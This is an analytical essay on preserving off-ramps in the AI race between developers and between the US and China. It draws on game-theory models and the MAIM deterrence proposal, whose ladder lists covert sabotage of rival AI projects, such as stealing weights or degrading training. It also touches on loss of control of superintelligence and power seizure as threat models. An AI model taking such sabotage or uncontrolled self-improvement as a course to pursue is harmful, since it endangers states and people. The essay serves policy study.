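# Preserving off-ramps in competition between AI developers and states

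## What an off-ramp is, and who is competing in AI

An off-ramp is a course of action that lets a party to a rivalry stop or reverse escalation with strategic and political losses it can accept. The term comes from the exit ramps on American highways. According to *We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Cold War authors rarely if ever used the term, and it spread after the American admiral Mike Mullen spoke of on-ramps and off-ramps in 2008. The idea is somewhat older. In 1991 the British historian Lawrence Freedman compared escalation to an escalator that runs in both directions and has intermediate floors where a rider can step off and think.

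Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and many of them also say the technology is dangerous. In September 2026, amid prominent calls to slow down, the Associated Press reported that the United States and China were still racing despite voicing their own concerns about the risks (*China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, 2026). A competitor in that position could use a way out, but whether it has one depends on three conditions.

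A competitor must be physically able to stop. Suppose a government sends fishing boats into disputed waters, under orders to keep their radios off until they arrive. Two hours later its foreign minister settles the dispute by telephone, but the government can't call the boats back because nobody can reach them.

An off-ramp must let a competitor stop without leaving it exposed to its rival. Suppose two cafés on the same street have been opening earlier to catch commuters, and both owners are exhausted. Either could go back to opening at eight, but whoever did so alone would lose the morning trade, so both keep opening early.

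Its leaders must also be able to survive the decision politically. For example, a minister might have sworn in parliament to keep a border crossing shut until the neighbouring country apologises. Reopening it would be easy and safe, but she would be out of office within a week unless the neighbour gave her something she could present as an apology.

CSIS defines off-ramps by the last of these, as ways for both sides to back away while saving face. It suggests that domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle for leaders than the adversary is. The emphasis on saving face suits nuclear crises, where both sides usually keep their arsenals when they step back. In a contest over technology, a party that stops may lose what it was competing for, so exposure needs its own condition. A government that wants to continue can decline even an off-ramp that meets all three conditions. CSIS, for example,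 reads some of Russia's escalation in Ukraine as deliberate.

### Stopping, slowing and reversing

A party that stops keeps what it has but adds nothing, while one that slows continues to add at a lower rate. In AI, deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities is usually called pacing. Reversing is more demanding because the party gives up something it already has, for example by withdrawing a product from the market.

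How much of this a developer can do depends on the step it has taken. Training a large model takes weeks or months of computation, and developers save copies of the partly trained model along the way. A developer that pauses can later resume from the last copy. It loses time and pays for idle chips, but it keeps what it has built.

Selling access to a finished model is also easy to undo, provided the weights stay on the developer's own machines. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run the model. Some developers publish them, which makes the model open-weight. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, those options "are lost permanently",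 since others can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies.

According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot opened paid access to that model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during those twelve days by switching off the service, but not after it released the weights on the promised date.

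Published methods are at least as hard to recall. Once other researchers understand a training technique, they can rebuild it in their own code, even if the original paper is deleted. Some of a closed model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another's. The new model still works if the owner of the original switches it off. A company can therefore reverse a step it took without undoing the effects on everyone else.

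### Two contests that feed each other

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for customers, investment and staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American ones, and their Chinese rivals include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. This competition already affects safety work, as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, describes. In his chapter on competition, Miles Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their policies that they may relax safeguards if others do. He also writes that by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that more mature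 testing explains part of the change but doubts it explains all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

The other contest is between the United States and China. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes them as rival superpowers that each see AI as critical to the struggle for supremacy. He thinks binding agreements between them are probably out of reach for now, although the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

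Companies cite competition between states as a reason to let them continue. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned American senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times. The same argument can support restrictions on the rival. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged tighter export controls in July 2026, arguing that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

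Officials, in turn, cite competition between companies. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said it showed how competitive the race was, and that President Trump had been right to cancel his predecessor's rules on AI. American rhetoric also affects the debate in China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the American Action Plan, which speaks of a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. A company that might accept a slowdown among its American rivals can thus cite China as a reason not to, while a government that might ease off can cite the other country's companies.

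Observers disagree about whether China is racing toward the same goal as the United States. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. The strategy concentrates on spreading AI through industry, and Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. Several Chinese chief executives say they want AGI, but their companies invest a fraction of what American companies do. This matters for off-ramps because a country that sees AI as something like electricity can benefit from it even if it comes second.

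### The security dilemma and decisive strategic advantage

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, in which two parties can escalate even though neither wants to. One state takes a step to make itself safer. Its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive or offensive, so it assumes the worst and responds in kind. The first state then sees a build-up that seems to confirm its fears, and each begins to worry that waiting will mean facing a stronger opponent.

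In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes this worse. Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but progress in AI is contained in datasets, private computing clusters and code, which their owners can copy or conceal. Sheehan writes that without information about the other side's testing and guardrails, leaders in both countries will assume that their rival is sacrificing safety for speed. Restraint is also hard to verify, because a laboratory that has paused looks much the same from outside as one that has only stopped talking about its work.

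Kreps argues that if ambiguity is what makes the competition dangerous, a quick and visible advance to AGI may be safer than a long and unclear one. In her view, a slowdown prolongs the dangerous period unless the parties use the time to show each other what they are doing. Her argument assumes that governments can monitor one another's test results and computing use. She places AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He sees the speed itself as the hazard, because hurried developers cut corners.

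The fear of falling behind becomes extreme for anyone who expects a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. They usually reason that AGI is near and will arrive suddenly, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human direction. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. Transformer reports that this reasoning spread in policy circles under President Biden and helped to shape the controls on chip exports to China. People who accept it believe that coming second means losing everything, so for them almost no exit meets the condition on exposure.

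James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would confer such power over a nuclear-armed state. An attacker would have to destroy or block nearly all of that state's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, using a plan it could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such a state. Fearon's argument seems sound about invasion, but it does not cover a loss of markets or influence, and nuclear deterrence does not protect a company that falls behind. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to win everything may still attack first.

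### Where the contest stood in late 2026

The most capable AI models were improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Openly available models were already powerful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

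American models led on every general measure, but the size of their lead depended on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks. Caixin Global (2026) reported the percentage gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure.

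| Source | Date | Comparison | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Top models, performance | around 3% |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five domains | about 8 months |
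| Caixin Global | April 2026 | Top models, performance | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Chinese models against the US frontier | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months because percentages compare scores on a single day and omit how long the follower needs to catch up. All the figures describe models that outsiders could test, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

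A developer thinking of slowing down needs to know how the gap would change as well as how large it is today. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed. Simple arithmetic shows how much the answer could vary. If the leader is L days ahead at the frontier's normal pace, then slows to a fraction f of that pace while the follower moves at a fraction r, the lead runs out after L/(r − f) days. With the follower at full speed (r = 1), a 93-day lead would last 93 days if the leader stopped completely and 186 days if it continued at half speed. But tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that part of China's capability derives from America's, through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If an American slowdown also cut the follower to three-quarters speed, the leader at half speed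 would keep its lead for 372 days. If it cut the follower to half speed, the lead would not shrink.

Governments can try to lower r directly. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That delay would make an American slowdown less risky for the United States. But the security dilemma applies here too, because Beijing could easily see such a cutoff as an attempt to hold China down.

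### The case against keeping an exit in view

Many strategists distrust visible exits because a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and a party that openly prepares to step back gives its rival a reason to push a little harder. China's record lends this argument some support. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* observes that none of China's foreign policy crises since a clash with Vietnam in 1988 has become a war, partly because Beijing tends to back down when it meets strong resistance. Defense One (2023) describes a case of yielding to pressure instead. The United Arab Emirates halted its campaign against the Houthi-held port of Hodeidah in Yemen under American and UN pressure. Four years later the war continued, and the Houthis, emboldened by the Emirati exit, had dug in.

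Neither case is conclusive. NBR also credits China's good working relations with the other great powers, and resistance can persuade a government to back down only if it has a way to do so. The Yemen argument rests on a guess that the Houthis would have compromised if the offensive had continued, though it is still a fair warning about an exit that one side takes while the other gives up nothing. In favor of off-ramps, CSIS warns that too forceful a show of Western resolve could convince President Putin that he is cornered and must escalate. It also notes that Mullen, who popularized the term, presented off-ramps as a way to strengthen deterrence.

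The objection is harder to answer in AI than in a military crisis. A developer can exploit a competitor's pause just by continuing to work, while a state has to move troops and risk a war to exploit a rival's restraint at a border.

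## When stopping pays: the incentives to race or hold back

A government or company deciding whether to take an off-ramp has to guess what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this situation in two competing ways.

One description of the incentives to race or hold back is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The police question two suspects separately and offer each a shorter sentence for betraying the other. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. The other description is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts his partner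 has no reason to leave, but one who doubts his partner goes after the hare.

A prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma can both end with everyone racing, but an off-ramp is usable only in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing even if it is certain its rival will stop, so reassurance can't make stopping attractive unless the rewards also change. Reassurance is enough in a trust dilemma because each state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

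### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two states must each choose to race or hold back. The table shows what one of them receives, and its rival faces the same rewards. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average. Racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so holding back is better when q is above 2/3. A state that is 70% sure its rival will hold back should do the same, while one that is only 60% sure should keep racing, even though both states prefer joint restraint to any other outcome.

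If the reward for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the state expects a decisive strategic advantage, racing is worth 3q + 2. That is more than the 4q from restraint at every probability, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Even if joint racing became more dangerous and its reward fell from 2 to 1, racing would still be the better choice however much the state trusted its rival.

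Finally, if the reward for mutual restraint returns from 5 to 3 and the lone restrainer's reward rises from 0 to 1, holding back is worth 2q + 1, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A guarantee of access to whatever the rival builds might have this effect by making misplaced trust less harmful. Credible signals of restraint work differently, by raising q.

Laboratory evidence supports the emphasis on expectations. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Robyn Dawes reviewed experiments on such dilemmas and concluded that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to believe that others will not defect. Governments may behave differently from laboratory volunteers when national survival is at stake.

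### Whether a lone racer would come out ahead

Which game describes AI depends largely on whether a state gains more by racing while its rival holds back than when both hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it gains less by racing. They grant two beliefs held by supporters of an American crash programme to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks). The first is that whichever state builds it first would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman then argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is dangerous for the state that races.

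A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent to another state's AI project has a reason to attack that project before it succeeds. The state running the project would be safe from attack if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the two would not be racing. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be hard to conceal. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win the race itself, but that implies a race too close to leave time for safety work.

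The racer might also lose control of its own system. A system would have to improve extremely fast to overpower every other army and their AI, and methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement. Even if the state kept control, a few officials or executives would have the means to seize power at home, so an American victory meant to protect democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with a state that gets a reward of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. By the arithmetic above, that state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think inspectors would not need to catch every violation.

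Another example in the paper is less comforting. Suppose American leaders are 90% sure they can control superintelligence, and see a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will race, because racing carries a 10% risk of extinction and restraint carries a 20% risk of Chinese dominance. They would stop only if they were more than 90% sure of China's restraint. This too is a trust dilemma, but stopping requires nearly complete trust. So even if AI competition is a trust dilemma, a cautious government may still race.

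*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), derives a condition that separates the two games. In its model, two identical countries choose once, at the same moment, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount B. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the catastrophic risks that follow.

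Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the cautious country's chance. If the winner receives A and the loser B, the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in what RAND calls a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma. For example, if the winner receives 100, the loser receives 20, and the cautious country wins a quarter of the time, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 80, or 20. Both countries then race if the shared cost is 10. At a shared cost of 30, joint restraint becomes stable, and each country does better by holding back if it thinks the other will do so with probability above 20/30, or 2/3.

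Despite the report's title, the prisoner's dilemma is only one of its two results. One of the model's assumptions also favors racing. Both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, so a country that joins a race adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two reckless projects might be more dangerous than one, which would change the countries' strategies.

They also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an understanding. The threat works best when AGI seems distant, because a breakdown would then reduce ordinary returns over many rounds. As AGI approaches, the final prize matters more. Even when AGI is distant, the threat works only if the countries earn more in the meantime at the baseline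 pace than they would if both accelerated, and a government relying on AI for economic growth may doubt that they do.

### When the rival will race anyway

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a terrible risk will not stop a race if the winner takes everything and both sides suffer the disaster. Suppose an AGI costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, whoever deploys it first gains 100. If it is not, each side loses 200. The leader's expected loss is 60 (50 − 100 − 10). The follower's is 100, because it wins nothing and still faces the disaster. Each side would therefore rather lead than follow, even though it expects to lose either way.

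If the harm from the disaster doubles to 400, the expected losses become 160 and 200. Leading is still better by 40, because the disaster harms both sides equally. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which states deploy despite an expected loss, and shows that this range widens as the potential disaster gets worse. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to Washington and Beijing, arguing that both understand the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

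A competitor that considers itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If the rival's system in Tan's example had only a 30% chance of being safe, following would mean an expected loss of 140, and the advantage of leading would grow from 40 to 80. With this gap in safety, a worse disaster strengthens the case for racing. Tan finds this reasoning in how Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have justified their companies' work.

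Tan's result depends on the assumption that someone will deploy. If both sides waited in his example, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 60. He deliberately leaves this possibility out because he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The RAND model gives the same answer under that assumption, because its shared loss also no longer affects the choice once the rival accelerates. Tan's argument is persuasive for the last days of a race against a determined opponent, but it applies much less to states that can still influence each other's plans.

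He also assumes that a state cannot reduce the danger by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption in a model of two companies that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the most capable model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and the risk can grow as that gap widens. A follower adds no danger until it catches up, so a leader that slows down protects both companies. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. At intermediate levels, the companies may settle into either racing or pacing. When the risk is high, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

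A leader can sometimes slow down without losing much. In one modeled intermediate case, a leader that slows while its rival is determined to race gives up about 1.5% of the value it would get by racing itself. Its lead protects it only until the rival catches up, so the length of the lead matters. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If companies hide their internal models until release, a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

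### The case for racing and the reply

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing before disputing it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, which an authoritarian state could use to abolish free elections and make its rule permanent. On this view, a democracy that holds back risks its own survival if such a state is racing or soon will be.

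Supporters can add that restraint is hard to verify, so a democracy has little reason to believe a rival's promise to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the American Enterprise Institute, which argued against the ban on superintelligence that prominent researchers called for in October 2025. The institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese company, had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

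Some reasons to race do not depend on beating anyone. Earlier AGI could bring earlier cures for diseases. Safety researchers may learn most from the most capable models and may soon need those models as assistants, so a slowdown could delay their work too. The competitive reasons to race are also stronger if recursive self-improvement is close, because even a short lead could then be decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and that technical safety research addresses only some of them. A perfectly obedient AGI could still serve a dictator, and a rival could still start a war to stop it from being completed. Laws and treaties take time to write, however capable the models are. Speed also hurts technical research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

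Winning the race may also bring less power than it seems to promise. A state might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and a lead of one step might achieve little. Followers can steal models, copy them through distillation, or sabotage a project that frightens them. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but it would also raise the risk that nobody controls the result.

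The authors translate these arguments into payoffs, again only for illustration. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one reward at a time.

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The prize is smaller | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing never does worse |
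| Cooperation brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

With the paper's final payoffs, a state should hold back if the probability that its rival will do so is above 1/3. But the game becomes a trust dilemma only at the last step, when the paper raises the payoff for joint restraint on the grounds that cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce the risks. A supporter of racing who thinks cooperation is unworkable can accept the earlier steps and still favor racing. The paper's case would be stronger if it lowered the payoff for racing alone much further, since a lone racer that cuts corners also endangers itself, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

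Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races pushes its opponent to do the same. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI yet, pointing to low government investment in frontier systems and to the many developers that still published their models' weights. By September 2026 the Associated Press was describing the United States and China as racing, so that evidence is dated. However, China's official strategy still concentrates on spreading AI through industry.

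Katzke and Futerman argue that governments could check whether a rival was pursuing superintelligence, because the project would need enormous data centres that would be visible without an inspection. They concede that checking would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. The critics of racing make a stronger case that it is dangerous than that a government could know its rival had stopped.

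### The beliefs that decide

Someone who sees little danger in AI may face no dilemma between racing and holding back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always develop unsafely earn more points per round than two who always develop safely. Without any risk of disaster, both players prefer to race and neither wants an exit. Over the whole game, two safe players can each expect 59 points, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety therefore gives the higher expected score once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

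Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a loss of control must be before a state would pause. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Beliefs about the race | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
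| Winner takes all; a lone racer wins 82% of the time | 1.6 times the prize | 8.9 times |
| Winner takes all; a lone racer wins 68% of the time | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value; a lone racer wins 82% of the time | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

In each row, the states race below the lower threshold and face a trust dilemma between the two thresholds. Above the higher one, each stops regardless of what the other does. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes restraint easier. James Fearon's doubt that AGI would let anyone dominate a nuclear-armed state matters in practice because it implies a smaller prize.

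Whether a government races depends largely on how it compares defeat with extinction. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. A leader who agreed would weigh the harm of catastrophe far above the benefit of winning. One who considered defeat as bad as extinction would see no added harm in catastrophe, and would race. The purpose of a pause also matters. Roussel and colleagues model a delay after which someone still wins, whereas Katzke and Futerman discuss an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. A state that fears defeat has more reason to accept the agreement than the delay.

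Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing the safety summits and institutes that followed the expert warnings of 2023. But the evidence is mixed, since the White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. It would also not be enough for a trust dilemma if only one government changed its mind, because each side must expect the other to hold back.

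Leaders and followers may reach different conclusions even when they agree about the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far ahead can sometimes choose to pause whatever its rival does, while the one behind still gambles on overtaking it. The title of the 2026 experiment reports a similar pattern, in which falling behind drives players toward unsafe development. Tan warns that inspections could make this worse near the end of a race, because a side that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unfinished system. He proposes guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. In his model, with the numbers used earlier, the loser's share would have to reach about 48% to remove both sides' incentive to deploy earlier than is best for the two of them together.

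## Escalation ladders and the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that fears losing an AI race can keep racing, hold back, or try to stop its rival, first by threatening to sabotage the rival's project and then by doing it. In 2025 three American authors proposed turning that threat into a policy of deterrence. They borrowed their main tool, the escalation ladder, from Cold War nuclear strategists.

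### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's thresholds

An escalation ladder lists the possible moves in a conflict from mildest to most severe. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published the most famous one, with 44 rungs, in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. On the lowest rung, the two sides only hint that a crisis exists. A nuclear weapon first goes off on rung 15, and on the highest rung, which Kahn named spasm war, both sides fire everything they have. Kahn wanted to show that leaders have many choices between giving in and destroying each other, and can therefore stop at many points. He marked some of the gaps between rungs as thresholds, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, where one more step would change the nature of the conflict.

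Kahn also wrote about escalation dominance, which *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes as the ability to threaten the next level credibly enough to make an opponent retreat. Suppose two countries' coastguards are ramming each other's boats around a disputed reef, and only one country has a strong navy. The weaker country has a reason to settle before the warships arrive. But the stronger country's navy gives it little leverage if everyone expects the ships to stay in port. And the weaker country can safely settle only if it believes the stronger one will then stop pushing.

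Kahn's ladder shows where a conflict could stop, but not why it would stop there. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who can't negotiate can still settle on a limit if it stands out so clearly that each expects the other to notice it. Such limits tend to be differences of kind. A ban on all poison gas is clearer than a rule allowing a little, which would leave each side guessing how much, where and against whom. During the Korean War, American pilots had orders not to bomb bases across the Yalu River in China. A river makes a good limit because both sides can see whether a bomb has landed across it.

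States also respect an obvious threshold because a state that crosses it has to find another one that its enemy will recognise, and the enemy then has less reason to expect that state to stop there.

Real crises may skip rungs of the ladder. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI-enabled operations below the level of open fighting could turn a minor crisis directly into a major war. A government might also skip rungs on purpose if it thinks a mild first move would only warn the target.

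Even when neither side skips a rung, the two may disagree about how escalatory a move is. Generous and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, say it is unclear how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war. A government might bomb a data centre and see this as a limited strike against one research project. If the building also handled the target's military logistics, the target could see the strike as the start of a war.

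### How MAIM works

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the ladder to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues, as Katzke and Futerman do, that a state's bid for superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to attack. If the bid succeeded, the state might be able to find every submarine and mobile launcher that its enemies rely on for nuclear retaliation. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.

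Rival states also have the means to sabotage an AI project. Large data centres stand above ground, where nothing can currently protect them from hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state bidding for dominance should expect sabotage before it finishes, and that a state that understands this will not try. They think the great powers are already in this situation, with or without a treaty.

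Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is complete, so the threatened state has to guess what its rival will regard as too close. The authors propose this ladder to make the guess easier:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; spying on staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights; quietly degrading training; making chips fail more often |
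| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats to targets unrelated to AI |

The proposal includes several measures to keep the standoff stable. Each side should publicise its escalation ladder and its readiness to use it, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. States should improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities in case someone fires missiles anyway. They should keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. They should agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable.

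Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually carry them out, reading a developer's code on site and reporting only whether it complies. They also mention joint off-switches. In their view, the standoff should last only until states have built something more cooperative.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment at about 70%. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three claims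 hold. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate that MAIM can fail at any of three steps even if each step is more likely than not to succeed.

Delaney also ranks the possible attacks by severity, and his list differs from the one above. It includes repeated assassinations of leading researchers, which he ranks below conventional missile strikes, and it ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. If analysts discussing the same theory produce different ladders, two hostile governments probably would too.

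### What would let the target step back

At the level of espionage, the rival has made no demand for the target to meet, and the target may not know it is being watched. The target can make spying less necessary by inviting inspectors. But if it discovers the spies first, it will probably tighten its security, and the rival will then know less about the project and have a new reason to worry about it.

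A different problem with covert sabotage is that the attacker gains time without telling anyone to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, so a saboteur can easily hide. But if the engineers blame faulty chips, they will replace the chips and start again. The attacker also can't easily tell whether the target has had second thoughts, because a project slowed by sabotage looks much like one slowed by its managers.

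The target of an open cyberattack at least learns that another state objects, and it can respond by stopping if it knows which activity caused the attack. If the attacker objects to recursive self-improvement, for example, the developer could end that work and keep selling its existing models. But from outside, the attacker would still see a building using a great deal of power. It would need inspectors to confirm the change, and they would have to keep coming back because the developer could resume from a saved copy.

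A missile strike stops work at one site. Satellites can confirm the damage, but not that the targeted state has given up, since it may have copies of the weights and other computers elsewhere. Ending the project just after a foreign attack on their own soil would also be far harder for its leaders to defend at home than a quiet cancellation. If the conflict then spread beyond AI, the fighting might continue even if the state ended the project.

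Open cyberattacks therefore seem to leave a better off-ramp than any other form of sabotage, because the target knows that someone objects and its leaders still have room to respond. But that off-ramp depends on a specific demand and on inspections that neither government has yet accepted.

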